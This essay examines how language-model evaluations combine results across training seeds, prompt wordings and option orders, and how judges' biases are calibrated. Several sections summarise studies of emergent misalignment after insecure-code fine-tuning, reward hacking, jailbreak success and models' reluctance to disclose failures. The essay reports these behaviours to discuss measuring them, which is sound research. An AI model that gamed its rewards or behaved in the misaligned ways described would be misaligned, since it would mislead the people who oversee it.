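When a tester averages answers over both orders of the options, all the answers come from the same model. An average over training seeds combines answers from different models, and a developer usually releases only one of them.

An average over sampled answers is easy to defend because the share of bad answers in a large sample estimates the rate that the model's users will see. If the true rate is 6%, a sample of 1,000 independent answers has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. An average over training runs describes the training method, which helps in choosing between methods, but people use individual models rather than the average of ten.

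Collecting more answers doesn't make up for having few runs. Suppose a tester trains k models and collects n answers from each. Let V be the variance of the models' true rates, and let S be the average variance of a single answer from one model. The variance of the overall average is then

V/k + S/(kn)

Collecting more answers per model reduces only the second term. A tester with a million answers from each of three models knows those models very well, but has only three results from the training method.

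### One bad run in ten

One training method might produce ten models, of which one misbehaves on 60% of requests and the other nine never misbehave. A second method might produce ten models that each misbehave on 6% of requests. Both averages are 6%, but the developer should respond to them differently. With the first method, the developer can test every finished model, discard the bad one and look for what went wrong in that run. With the second, choosing another run won't help, so the developer has to change the method or add safeguards.

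The two methods also differ in how easily tests detect bad answers. A hundred answers from any model produced by the second method will almost certainly include a bad one. With the first method, even a million answers from one of the nine good models would provide no evidence that the tenth, bad model exists.

Few developers can afford ten runs. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of going bad, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of three runs is bad and the tester reports a rate of 0%. In another 24% of cases, exactly one is bad and the mean is 20%. The mean of three runs is therefore never close to the true average of 6%. The developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run.

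Training can split runs into groups like this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different seeds fell into two clusters, one that did well on longer problems and one that did not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where the chance of a successful run grows with model size. Average performance can therefore rise smoothly because a larger share of runs succeed, even though each run either succeeds or fails. Both papers concern capabilities, so they don't show how often safety behaviour splits.

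### Averages that recovered a pattern

The best case for averaging comes from a study of cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment by whether its description mentions survival or death. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether these biases come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B three times each on the models' original instruction data, changing only the seed. They then scored 32 biases from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic bias.

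Some biases were near zero with one seed and strong with another. Yet the averages over seeds correlated moderately with the scores of the original, fully fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The averages therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the original scores for OLMo and a third for T5. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the repeated runs used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. Averaging out the differences between runs is reasonable when the question is where biases usually come from.

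The published scores for each run show that the averages worked for different reasons in the two models. OLMo's three runs correlate with the original at between about 0.35 and 0.47, and their average correlates slightly more strongly than any of them, as expected if seeds only add noise. The T5 average resembled the original mainly because one of its three runs did, with a correlation of about 0.6, while the other two correlate at about 0 and 0.2.

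The three T5 runs scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on in-group bias, a preference for members of one's own group, and the original model scored 0.90. The runs' mean of 0.19 suggests a mild bias that none of them had. All three runs scored 51% on the knowledge test MMLU, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the difference between them.

### The same training with different safety results

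Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds per combination of model and dataset. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B gave a harmfulness of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

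Part of that gap came from sampling, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. But with 440 requests, sampling has a standard deviation of at most about two points, so five tests of a single model would typically span less than five points. The average was good enough for the main conclusion, since fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but it was less reliable for finer comparisons. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, although the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

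*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The paper estimates that training variation is about twice the sampling error. The models did not draw their answers at random, so this sampling error comes only from which 1,000 questions the test included. The ratio is very uncertain because the standard deviation across three runs, 4.4 points, has a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

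The mean of 73.8% also hides a fault in the second run, where the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A developer who saw the three runs separately could screen for this fault. All three models did, however, reason in Greek.

Larger models have shown similar differences in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. They compared each model's alignment score, from 0 to 10, with that of a version trained on secure code. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored for the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed.

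| Model | First seed | Second seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 0.67 |

All ten effects point the same way, so the seeds differ less than the significance results suggest. Still, Llama-3.1-70B has a larger mean effect than Qwen3-235B, even though only Qwen's effect was significant with both seeds.

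Schreiber and Goldstein also looked for the last step in a 40-step training run at which the model was not yet significantly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped at the average, step 18, would have stopped the second run too late.

Timing matters in the same way for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *SimHack* (2026), repeated runs of one training recipe start reward hacking at different times. If each run changes suddenly, the average over runs still rises gradually, so a developer who relied on the average would expect a warning period that no single run has.

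Some safety behaviours vary much more between runs than the abilities developers usually measure. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the result as consistent reward hacking, with broader misalignment in only some models and runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that models' willingness to disclose a failure was far less consistent across runs than their ability to solve the task. Stable task scores are therefore not a good reason to run a safety test on only one run.

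Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same objective and obtained +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure it calls behavioural dependence. Each result differed significantly from that run's own controls, but their mean is only about +0.03. A reader who saw only the mean would probably conclude that the objective had almost no effect. Significance within a run shows that the effect is real for that model, but not that another run would have an effect of the same sign.

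### Similar averages, different weaknesses

Two models can also fail equally often but on different requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They started with models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave every model the same safety training with two different seeds. The resulting 150 models each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

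For each prompt, the researchers measured how often a model failed to refuse. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. For models from two different runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, barely above the 0.779 for models trained on different data.

When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run, the correlation between the resulting models was only 0.844, even with its original seed. Small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations apparently produced a different model, so recording the seed does not guarantee that a developer can reproduce a model's weaknesses.

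Averaging over runs was still the right way to compare datasets. The dataset explained 49% of the variation in models' overall failure rate, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. When the researchers used one model per dataset, 23.4% of comparisons ranked the datasets in the opposite order from the six-model averages. Using three pretraining runs reduced the typical error from 3.4 percentage points to 2.0.

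But a list of the prompts that defeat a model has to be made by testing that model. Of the prompts that succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model, 75% did so on another model from the same pretraining run, and 61% did so on a model from a different run on the same data. The models had at most a billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger models.

### What a mean of three runs can rule out

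Many papers on misalignment report only the mean of a few runs. For example, in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on advice that was acceptable in its own setting, such as keeping research data. The models then gave bad advice in other settings, such as keeping app users' private data. The researchers generally repeated their experiments three times with different seeds and reported the mean.

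Their main finding doesn't depend on one unlucky run. On questions of gender equality, for instance, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards, depending on the model. But the means don't show how closely the three runs agreed. For Llama-3.2-3B on privacy, the mean of 31.2% could come from three runs near 31%, or from one run above 90% and two near zero.

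Low means are more informative, because a rate can't be negative. If three runs have a mean of m, none of them can exceed 3m. On a general test of emergent misalignment, the fine-tuned models averaged 2% or less, so no run exceeded about 6%. This limit applies only to those three runs, and a fourth could still be much worse.

### When a standard deviation is enough

A mean with a standard deviation is enough when the claim is about the training method, the runs cluster around one value, and there are enough runs to show this. For a rate, a standard deviation as large as the mean is a warning that the runs do not cluster. Since no run can fall below zero, either some runs lie far above the mean or the runs split into groups. The ten-run example has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 19 points. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the models trained to show emergent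 misalignment had a mean rate of 18.0% and a standard deviation of 19.0 points. Those figures pool several models as well as seeds, so differences between the models may explain the large standard deviation.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that even one seed can be enough if results vary little between prompts and settings within the run. This is only partly convincing, because small variation between prompts means that the tester has measured this model precisely but is little evidence about V, the variance between models. The argument works best for quantities that training hardly affects, and *What Broke & Why* itself excludes small gains from reinforcement learning and any claim that a method is stable across runs.

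Researchers should show every run when the results differ in sign or fall into groups, or when a single bad run would matter. With only three runs, the full list is hardly longer than a mean and a standard deviation. For example, *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested models that learn from the majority vote among their own answers. In the first run, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. On the same problems, the second run gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. A researcher who stopped after the first run would have seen a net gain and reported that the method works.

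## Is disagreement between wordings noise or a finding?

A tester who asks one model the same question in five wordings has to combine the five answers into one result. The mean gives the share of all answers that are correct, but it doesn't show which questions the wrong answers belong to. A plurality vote keeps the answer the model gave most often and discards the rest. Worst-case scoring, the strictest rule, counts a question as correct only if the model got it right in every wording, so it treats a question the model missed once the same as one it missed five times.

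Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, each in five wordings. Model A gets 80 questions right in every wording and the other 20 wrong in every wording. Model B gets each question right in four wordings and wrong in one, and its errors fall evenly across the five wordings.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80% | 80% |
| Score on the worst single wording | 80% | 80% |
| Plurality vote | 80% | 100% |
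| Right in every wording | 80% | 0% |
| Right in at least one wording | 80% | 100% |

Some testers use "worst case" to mean the second row, the score on the wording with the lowest accuracy. That figure is the same for both models, because each scores exactly 80% on every wording. A tester who checks only whether accuracy changes with the wording would therefore call Model B perfectly robust.

Which model is better depends on how people use it. If a user tries two different wordings, Model B is right at least once on every question, but right both times on only 60% of them. For Model A, both figures are 80%. A model's two percentages always add up to twice its mean, so when two models have the same mean, the one that is right at least once on more questions is right both times on fewer.

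### Rigid scoring as the cause

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions.

The researchers compared two scoring methods. On multiple-choice tests, the rigid method used only the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, so it could mark a right answer wrong when a template led the model to phrase that answer differently. The other method used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether the model's reply matched the correct answer.

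On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA Diamond. On MATH, where the rigid method could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was already 0.96 and the judge made no difference, so a good rule can fix the problem without an LLM.

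These results show that much of the apparent sensitivity was not real, but a standard deviation of accuracies would also be zero for Model B. The paper's check with human graders is a better test. They marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates matter little. But it changed on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, yet 7 of its 50 sampled questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. A question counts as changed even if only one of the 12 templates gives a different result, but because people graded the answers, rigid scoring did not cause these changes.

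### Rewording the questions themselves

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions instead of the instructions. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, using settings meant to give the same answer each time. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. The paper separates three quantities:

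- strict accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every wording
- expected accuracy, its average over all wordings
- latent accuracy, the share it gets right in at least one wording

GPT-4.1 correctly answered 94.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the original wording. Its expected accuracy was 89.7%, and its strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in every wording, was 70.0%. It therefore answered 24% of the problems correctly in the original wording but incorrectly in at least one other. Reporting only a majority vote over the wordings, which scored 93.6%, would have hidden nearly all of these failures. Rigid scoring probably doesn't explain them, because the scorer accepted equivalent forms of a number.

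Faulty rewordings are a more serious worry, because a single one can make a model fail the strict test. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If the other 7.6% were faulty and spread at random, about half the problems would include at least one, since each problem has about eight rewordings. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter filter, which also required GPT-5 to accept each rewording and raised human agreement to about 97.7%. The share of problems on which GPT-4.1's majority answer differed from its original answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. Some of the instability therefore probably came from faulty rewordings, but the gap between strict and latent accuracy remained large.

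Gains and losses can cancel out, as with reordered options. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote. The published rates imply that, of 385 questions, it lost 22 correct answers and gained 22 others. On another 45, it switched between a wrong answer and no attempt.

Latent accuracy needs more care than strict accuracy. If a model answers an open question correctly in any wording, that is good evidence that it has the knowledge, because a lucky guess is unlikely. On a four-option test, however, a model that saw each question in five wordings and guessed at random each time would be right at least once on 76% of the questions.

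### Wording compared with repetition

A model might give different answers even when the wording stays the same. In a follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving four models seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings were more often split between right and wrong than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. Song and colleagues found the reverse for option order in recent language models, where repetition alone produced most of the changes.

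The follow-up also looked for real pairs like Models A and B. Among 118 pairs of models whose mean accuracies were within two points of each other, 53% changed places when the tester required success on all five wordings instead of at least one. With two wordings and equal means, a reversal is certain unless the models tie, so the size of the reversals is more informative than their frequency. Each model led by more than two points on one of the measures in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal, on MMLU, was between LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, whose means were within 0.1 points of each other. LLaMA-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on getting all five wordings right and 9.3 points lower on getting at least one right.

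The mean can also mislead a developer about whether a change helped. When Faghih and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, its MMLU accuracy on the original wording rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points.

Even when a model gives the same answer to every wording, it may not have handled them all in the same way. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how combinations of words in a question pushed a model towards the correct answer. In examples where a new template left the answer unchanged, 60% to 80% of the influential combinations reversed their effect or changed greatly in strength. This is a reason not to assume that the answers would stay the same under an untested wording, though it doesn't make them wrong.

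### Does an LLM judge smooth over real differences?

When there is a correct answer to compare with, an LLM judge mostly removes spurious disagreement between wordings. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge's verdicts closely matched those of the human graders, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave similar results on ARC-Challenge. But an LLM judge can hide a failure to follow the requested format, which matters if another program has to read the answer. On multiple-choice questions, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) keeps this information by using an LLM judge only for replies that its pattern matching can't read and recording which method produced each verdict.

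When judges rate quality, which is a harder task, the wording of their own instructions matters. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings of the instructions, and asked every question twice. To avoid counting random variation as sensitivity to wording, they subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction was large enough to matter in practice. The largest reduction, about three times the next largest, was for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

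This subtraction can hide a fault. A judge that picks between two verdicts at random agrees with itself half the time, whether the wording stays the same or changes. The difference is zero, so the judge looks perfectly stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%.

### The prompt lottery

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. The study used five models as judges on 12 datasets, with five wordings of the instructions for each kind of judgment. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating one wording gave 0.89, while changing the wording gave 0.24 overall. The paper's breakdown by task and model averages 0.40, still far below the 0.80 that ten human annotators reached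 with the same wordings.

Agreement with people, however, barely depended on the wording. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the default's. The judges gave different scores to individual items, but no wording was clearly better than the others. This is what one would expect if much of the disagreement were noise, and pooling the wordings did help:

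| Dataset | Default wording | Most common score | Mean | Majority only | Majority, otherwise mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The figures are correlations with the human ratings. "Majority only", which Subasic and colleagues call plurality, accepts a score only if at least three of the five wordings produced it. They recommend this rule because it has the highest correlations. But it leaves out every item without a majority, and on tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of cases had none. Those are probably the harder items. When the researchers used the mean for those items, the rule did worse than the plain mean on two of the three datasets. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from skipping the cases on which the wordings disagreed.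 Skipping them can be useful if people review them, but the higher correlations don't show that voting works better on the full set.

The success of the plain mean is better evidence that disagreement between wordings is noise. But the researchers did not compare it with five sampled answers to a single wording, so part of the gain may come from asking more times.

Wording also affected which model ranked first. When four models answered reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD v2, rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, but on one set of dialogues the ranking never changed. Averaging over wordings would hide this difference.

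Some of this disagreement may come from wordings that set different standards. Under one prompt, the judges assess whether a response is understandable, and under another, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult but intelligible response could pass the first test and fail the second. Human annotators rated the pairs of prompts 76 out of 100 for requesting the same evaluation, a high score that still leaves room for such differences. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. If that is right, averaging over wordings mixes several measurements, and we can't assume it gives a better estimate of any one of them.

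### Values, where no answer is correct

If a model gives different answers to two equivalent wordings of a math problem, at least one answer is wrong. A question about a model's values has no answer key, so the tester must decide whether the model was inconsistent or the two wordings differed in meaning.

The critic who reran parts of *Utility Engineering* came across this problem. *Utility Engineering* asked models to choose between outcomes such as 600 Christians being saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims being saved, without saying what would happen to the other group. The critic added this to each option, so that one described 600 Christians being saved and 500 Muslims dying, and the other described the reverse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, although the exchange rates did not become exactly equal.

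The critic suggested that the models had treated the original options as two pieces of news, not as a decision about whom to save. GPT-4o-mini's odd choice of $30 over a human life fits this explanation. Once the options stated that the person would die if the model took the money, GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first.

Mazeika replied that the models' values were quite stable across phrasings, and that the team had tried several versions of the terminal-illness question with very similar results. He added that spelling out both outcomes describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not match exactly. He also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

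Both sides could be right about their own experiments. Several phrasings that omit the same detail may well produce similar answers, and a phrasing that includes that detail may still change the answer. But similar answers to the phrasings that omit it don't justify *Utility Engineering*'s broader claim that the exchange rates are deeply ingrained biases. If a bias weakens sharply when the question states who dies, it may partly reflect how the model understood the question.

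Averaging the two templates would hide their disagreement without showing whether it is noise. Suppose a model favours one country's citizens 90% of the time under the original template and 50% under the explicit one. The mean is 70%, which looks like a moderate preference, although the model showed a strong preference under one template and none under the other. Similarly, if one template gives an exchange rate of ten lives to one and the other gives one to one, their geometric mean, the average *Utility Engineering* uses to combine rates across models, is about 3.2 to one.

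The result would also depend on how many templates of each kind the tester wrote. The mean in the example is 82% with four original-style templates and one explicit template, but 58% with one original-style template and four explicit ones. Order counterbalancing doesn't have this problem, because two options have only two orders and neither changes what the options mean.

A tester can avoid the problem by fitting the utilities separately for each wording and pooling them only if they agree. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) applies this approach to the settings in which people use models. It found that the setting changed how models ranked countries, so it fitted separate utilities for each setting to check whether the exchange rates changed too.

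## Do calibrated scores still measure the same thing?

Unlike averaging, calibration depends on an estimate of the instrument's bias or error rates. Testers often make this estimate once and apply it everywhere. If the instrument errs differently in the real test, the correction adds a new error, which usually can't be detected from the adjusted score.

### Measuring position bias with empty questions

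One way to estimate a preference for certain slots is to remove the content. In *SCOPE* (2025), Jeong, Kim and Whangbo sent models 1,000 prompts that told them to choose an option but contained no question, with random letters as the options. They treated the share of choices that fell on each slot as the model's position bias. SCOPE then changes the test by putting correct answers more often in the slots that the model avoids. If the model picks slot i with probability p(i), the correct answer goes there with probability

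q(i) = (1/p(i)) / Σ (1/p(j))

Suppose a model picks slot A 70% of the time and each of the other three slots 10% of the time. SCOPE puts the correct answer in slot A on only 4.5% of questions. If the model chose purely by position, it would be right 12.7% of the time, rather than the 25% it would get if correct answers were spread evenly across the slots. Jeong and colleagues state this guessing rate as 1/n for n options, but their proof only shows that it can't be higher than 1/n. They report a rate of 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

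The neutral point therefore differs between models. If two models each know half the answers and choose by position on the rest, the model in the example scores 56.4% and one that favours no slot scores 62.5%. Both know the same amount, so their scores can't be compared without knowing each model's guessing rate.

The calculation also assumes that a model favours the same slots whether or not the prompt has content. If the model in the example switched its preference to slot B on real questions, it would score 29% from position alone, and SCOPE would reward the bias it was meant to remove.

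SCOPE's main evidence doesn't settle whether calibrated scores still measure the same thing. Jeong and colleagues asked each question five times and counted how often the answer stayed the same. On a test of common sense, SCOPE made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more consistent, but the number of questions the model got wrong all five times also rose from 34 to 59. The options stayed in the same order across the five repetitions, so a model that chose answers strictly by position would have looked perfectly consistent.

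### Is a bias without content the bias that acts on content?

Calibration can make a judge's verdicts less consistent. An older method, contextual calibration, replaces the options with "N/A", records how likely the model is to pick each letter, and uses those probabilities to adjust its real answers. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to six LLM judges on three sets of paired responses. It used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well each judge's verdicts agreed when the order and labels changed. For all six judges, average agreement was lower with the correction than without it. Qwen-14B had the largest drop, from 0.29 to 0.11.

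Judges that give scores can also favour particular numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* by asking five open-weight judges for random numbers within the scoring range. If a judge produces "4" in 40% of its random answers, twice the 20% that an even spread would give, the correction at full strength halves the weight of "4" in its real scores and rescales the rest. The researchers chose the strength of the correction using examples with human scores.

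Adding the real task's instructions to the random-number prompt changed the measured bias considerably and made the correction more useful in most cases. On news summaries, the average correlation with human scores was 0.34 without correction, 0.35 with the plain random-number prompt and 0.38 with the task instructions added. On sentence similarity, the figures were 0.62, 0.65 and 0.72, with most of the gain coming from one judge, Llama, which improved from 0.07 to 0.47. A judge's preference for certain numbers therefore depends partly on the task.

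The method failed when the judges rated the helpfulness of chatbot responses from 0 to 4. Four of the five judges gave most responses a 3, although the most common human score was 4. This preference for 3 came from judging real responses and barely appeared when the judges were asked for random numbers. The correction therefore treated 3 as underused and made it even more likely.

### Correcting towards consistency

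The method that gives *CalibraEval* its name uses real responses but needs no human labels. It presents each pair in three arrangements: the original, one in which the responses change places but keep their letters, and one in which each response gets the other's letter. It then looks for a rule that converts the judge's raw probability of answering "A" into a corrected one. If a, b and c are the corrected probabilities in the three arrangements, the rule should make this sum as small as possible over all pairs:

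(a + c − 1)² + (a − b)² − 0.5(a − c)²

The first term is zero when the same response is chosen after its letter changes. The second is zero when swapping the responses' positions makes no difference. Without the third term, a rule that set every probability to 0.5 would be a perfect solution.

The third term makes the method favour confident verdicts, even if the judge had only a weak preference. When the first two terms are zero, the sum is −0.5(2a − 1)², which is lowest when a is 0 or 1. A corrected probability of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that the judge had a strong preference.

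CalibraEval also assumes that the corrected probability of "A" never falls as the raw probability rises. This is reasonable if the judge favours the label "A" about equally on every pair. But if it favours "A" when comparing poems and "B" when comparing computer programs, a raw probability of 60% could reflect a preference for response B between two poems and a strong preference for response A between two programs. No single rule can correct both.

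In the experiments, the correction raised average agreement for all six judges. ChatGPT's rose from 0.41 to 0.46, and GPT-4o's rose by less than 0.01. ChatGPT's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known better answers, rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. These gains support the method for judges with a strong position bias. But agreement between arrangements doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a judge that always picked the longer response would give the same verdict in every arrangement.

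### Correcting a judge's error rates

Human labels make it possible to correct for mistakes as well as inconsistency. Suppose a judge flags answers in which a model misbehaves. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of misbehaving answers that it flags, and its specificity, q0, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true share of misbehaving answers is θ, the judge flags a share

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

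The first part consists of correct flags and the second of false alarms. Collecting the terms with θ gives p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + 1 − q0, and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The tester estimates q1 and q0 by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set of answers.

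The case against raw scores is strong. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% flags 30% of answers from a model that never misbehaves and 90% from one that always does. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also shrinks every true difference between models to 60% of its size. In simulations with these error rates, the 95% intervals around raw scores almost always missed the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

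Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models they studied. But they drew the calibration set at random from the same comparisons they were correcting, so this test couldn't show what happens when a tester reuses the error rates for a new model.

### A judge that raises fewer false alarms

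Suppose a tester calibrates a judge by measuring its sensitivity as 90% and its false-alarm rate as 30%, then uses it on a new model whose harmless answers cause false alarms only 20% of the time. If the new model misbehaves in 10% of its answers, the judge flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of all its answers, and the corrected rate is (0.27 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = −5%.

A negative rate is impossible, so the tester might report zero. The raw score was 17 percentage points too high and zero is 10 points too low, so the correction has brought the figure closer to the truth. But readers would now see no sign of a real problem that the raw score had exaggerated. With these error rates, the corrected score is zero or negative for any true rate up to about 14%.

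The negative corrected rate was a warning. A judge with a 30% false-alarm rate should flag at least about 30% of any model's answers, so a raw score of 27% suggests either chance or incorrect error rates. Rounding the corrected rate up to zero removes that warning. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, the corrected rate would have been 6.7%, which looks plausible.

A 95% interval doesn't solve the problem, because the formula that Lee and colleagues use allows for chance errors in the estimated rates but not for a change in the rates themselves. More calibration data therefore makes the wrong result look more certain. The formula also cuts off values below zero. With 1,000 test answers, the interval in this example runs from zero to about 9% with 100 labelled examples each of misbehaving and harmless answers, and from zero to about 2% with 1,000 of each.

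Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on stable error rates, and that differences in length, style or type of prompt could change them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact size of the resulting error. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were q1 and q0 in calibration but are r1 and r0 on the new model, then with large samples the corrected rate is wrong by

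[θ(r1 − q1) + (1 − θ)(q0 − r0)] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example this is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.8) / 0.6, or −15 percentage points. Weak judges are especially risky because the denominator is small when q0 + q1 is close to 1, so the same change in error rates has a larger effect.

### Error rates that differ between real models

Such changes can be much larger than in the example. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs may also involve harder tasks. But an agent with longer runs would still get a corrected score that is too low.

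*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

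| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | 4.8 |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the columns don't always subtract exactly. The raw scores ranked the models in the wrong order, and reusing Qwen's error rates more than doubled the mistake. The 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −49 to −19 points, so a tester would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Calibrating each model separately removed that confidence, but the interval for Gemma's accuracy then ran from 0% to 100%. On Gemma's answers, q0 + q1 − 1 was only 0.09, so the judge could hardly tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

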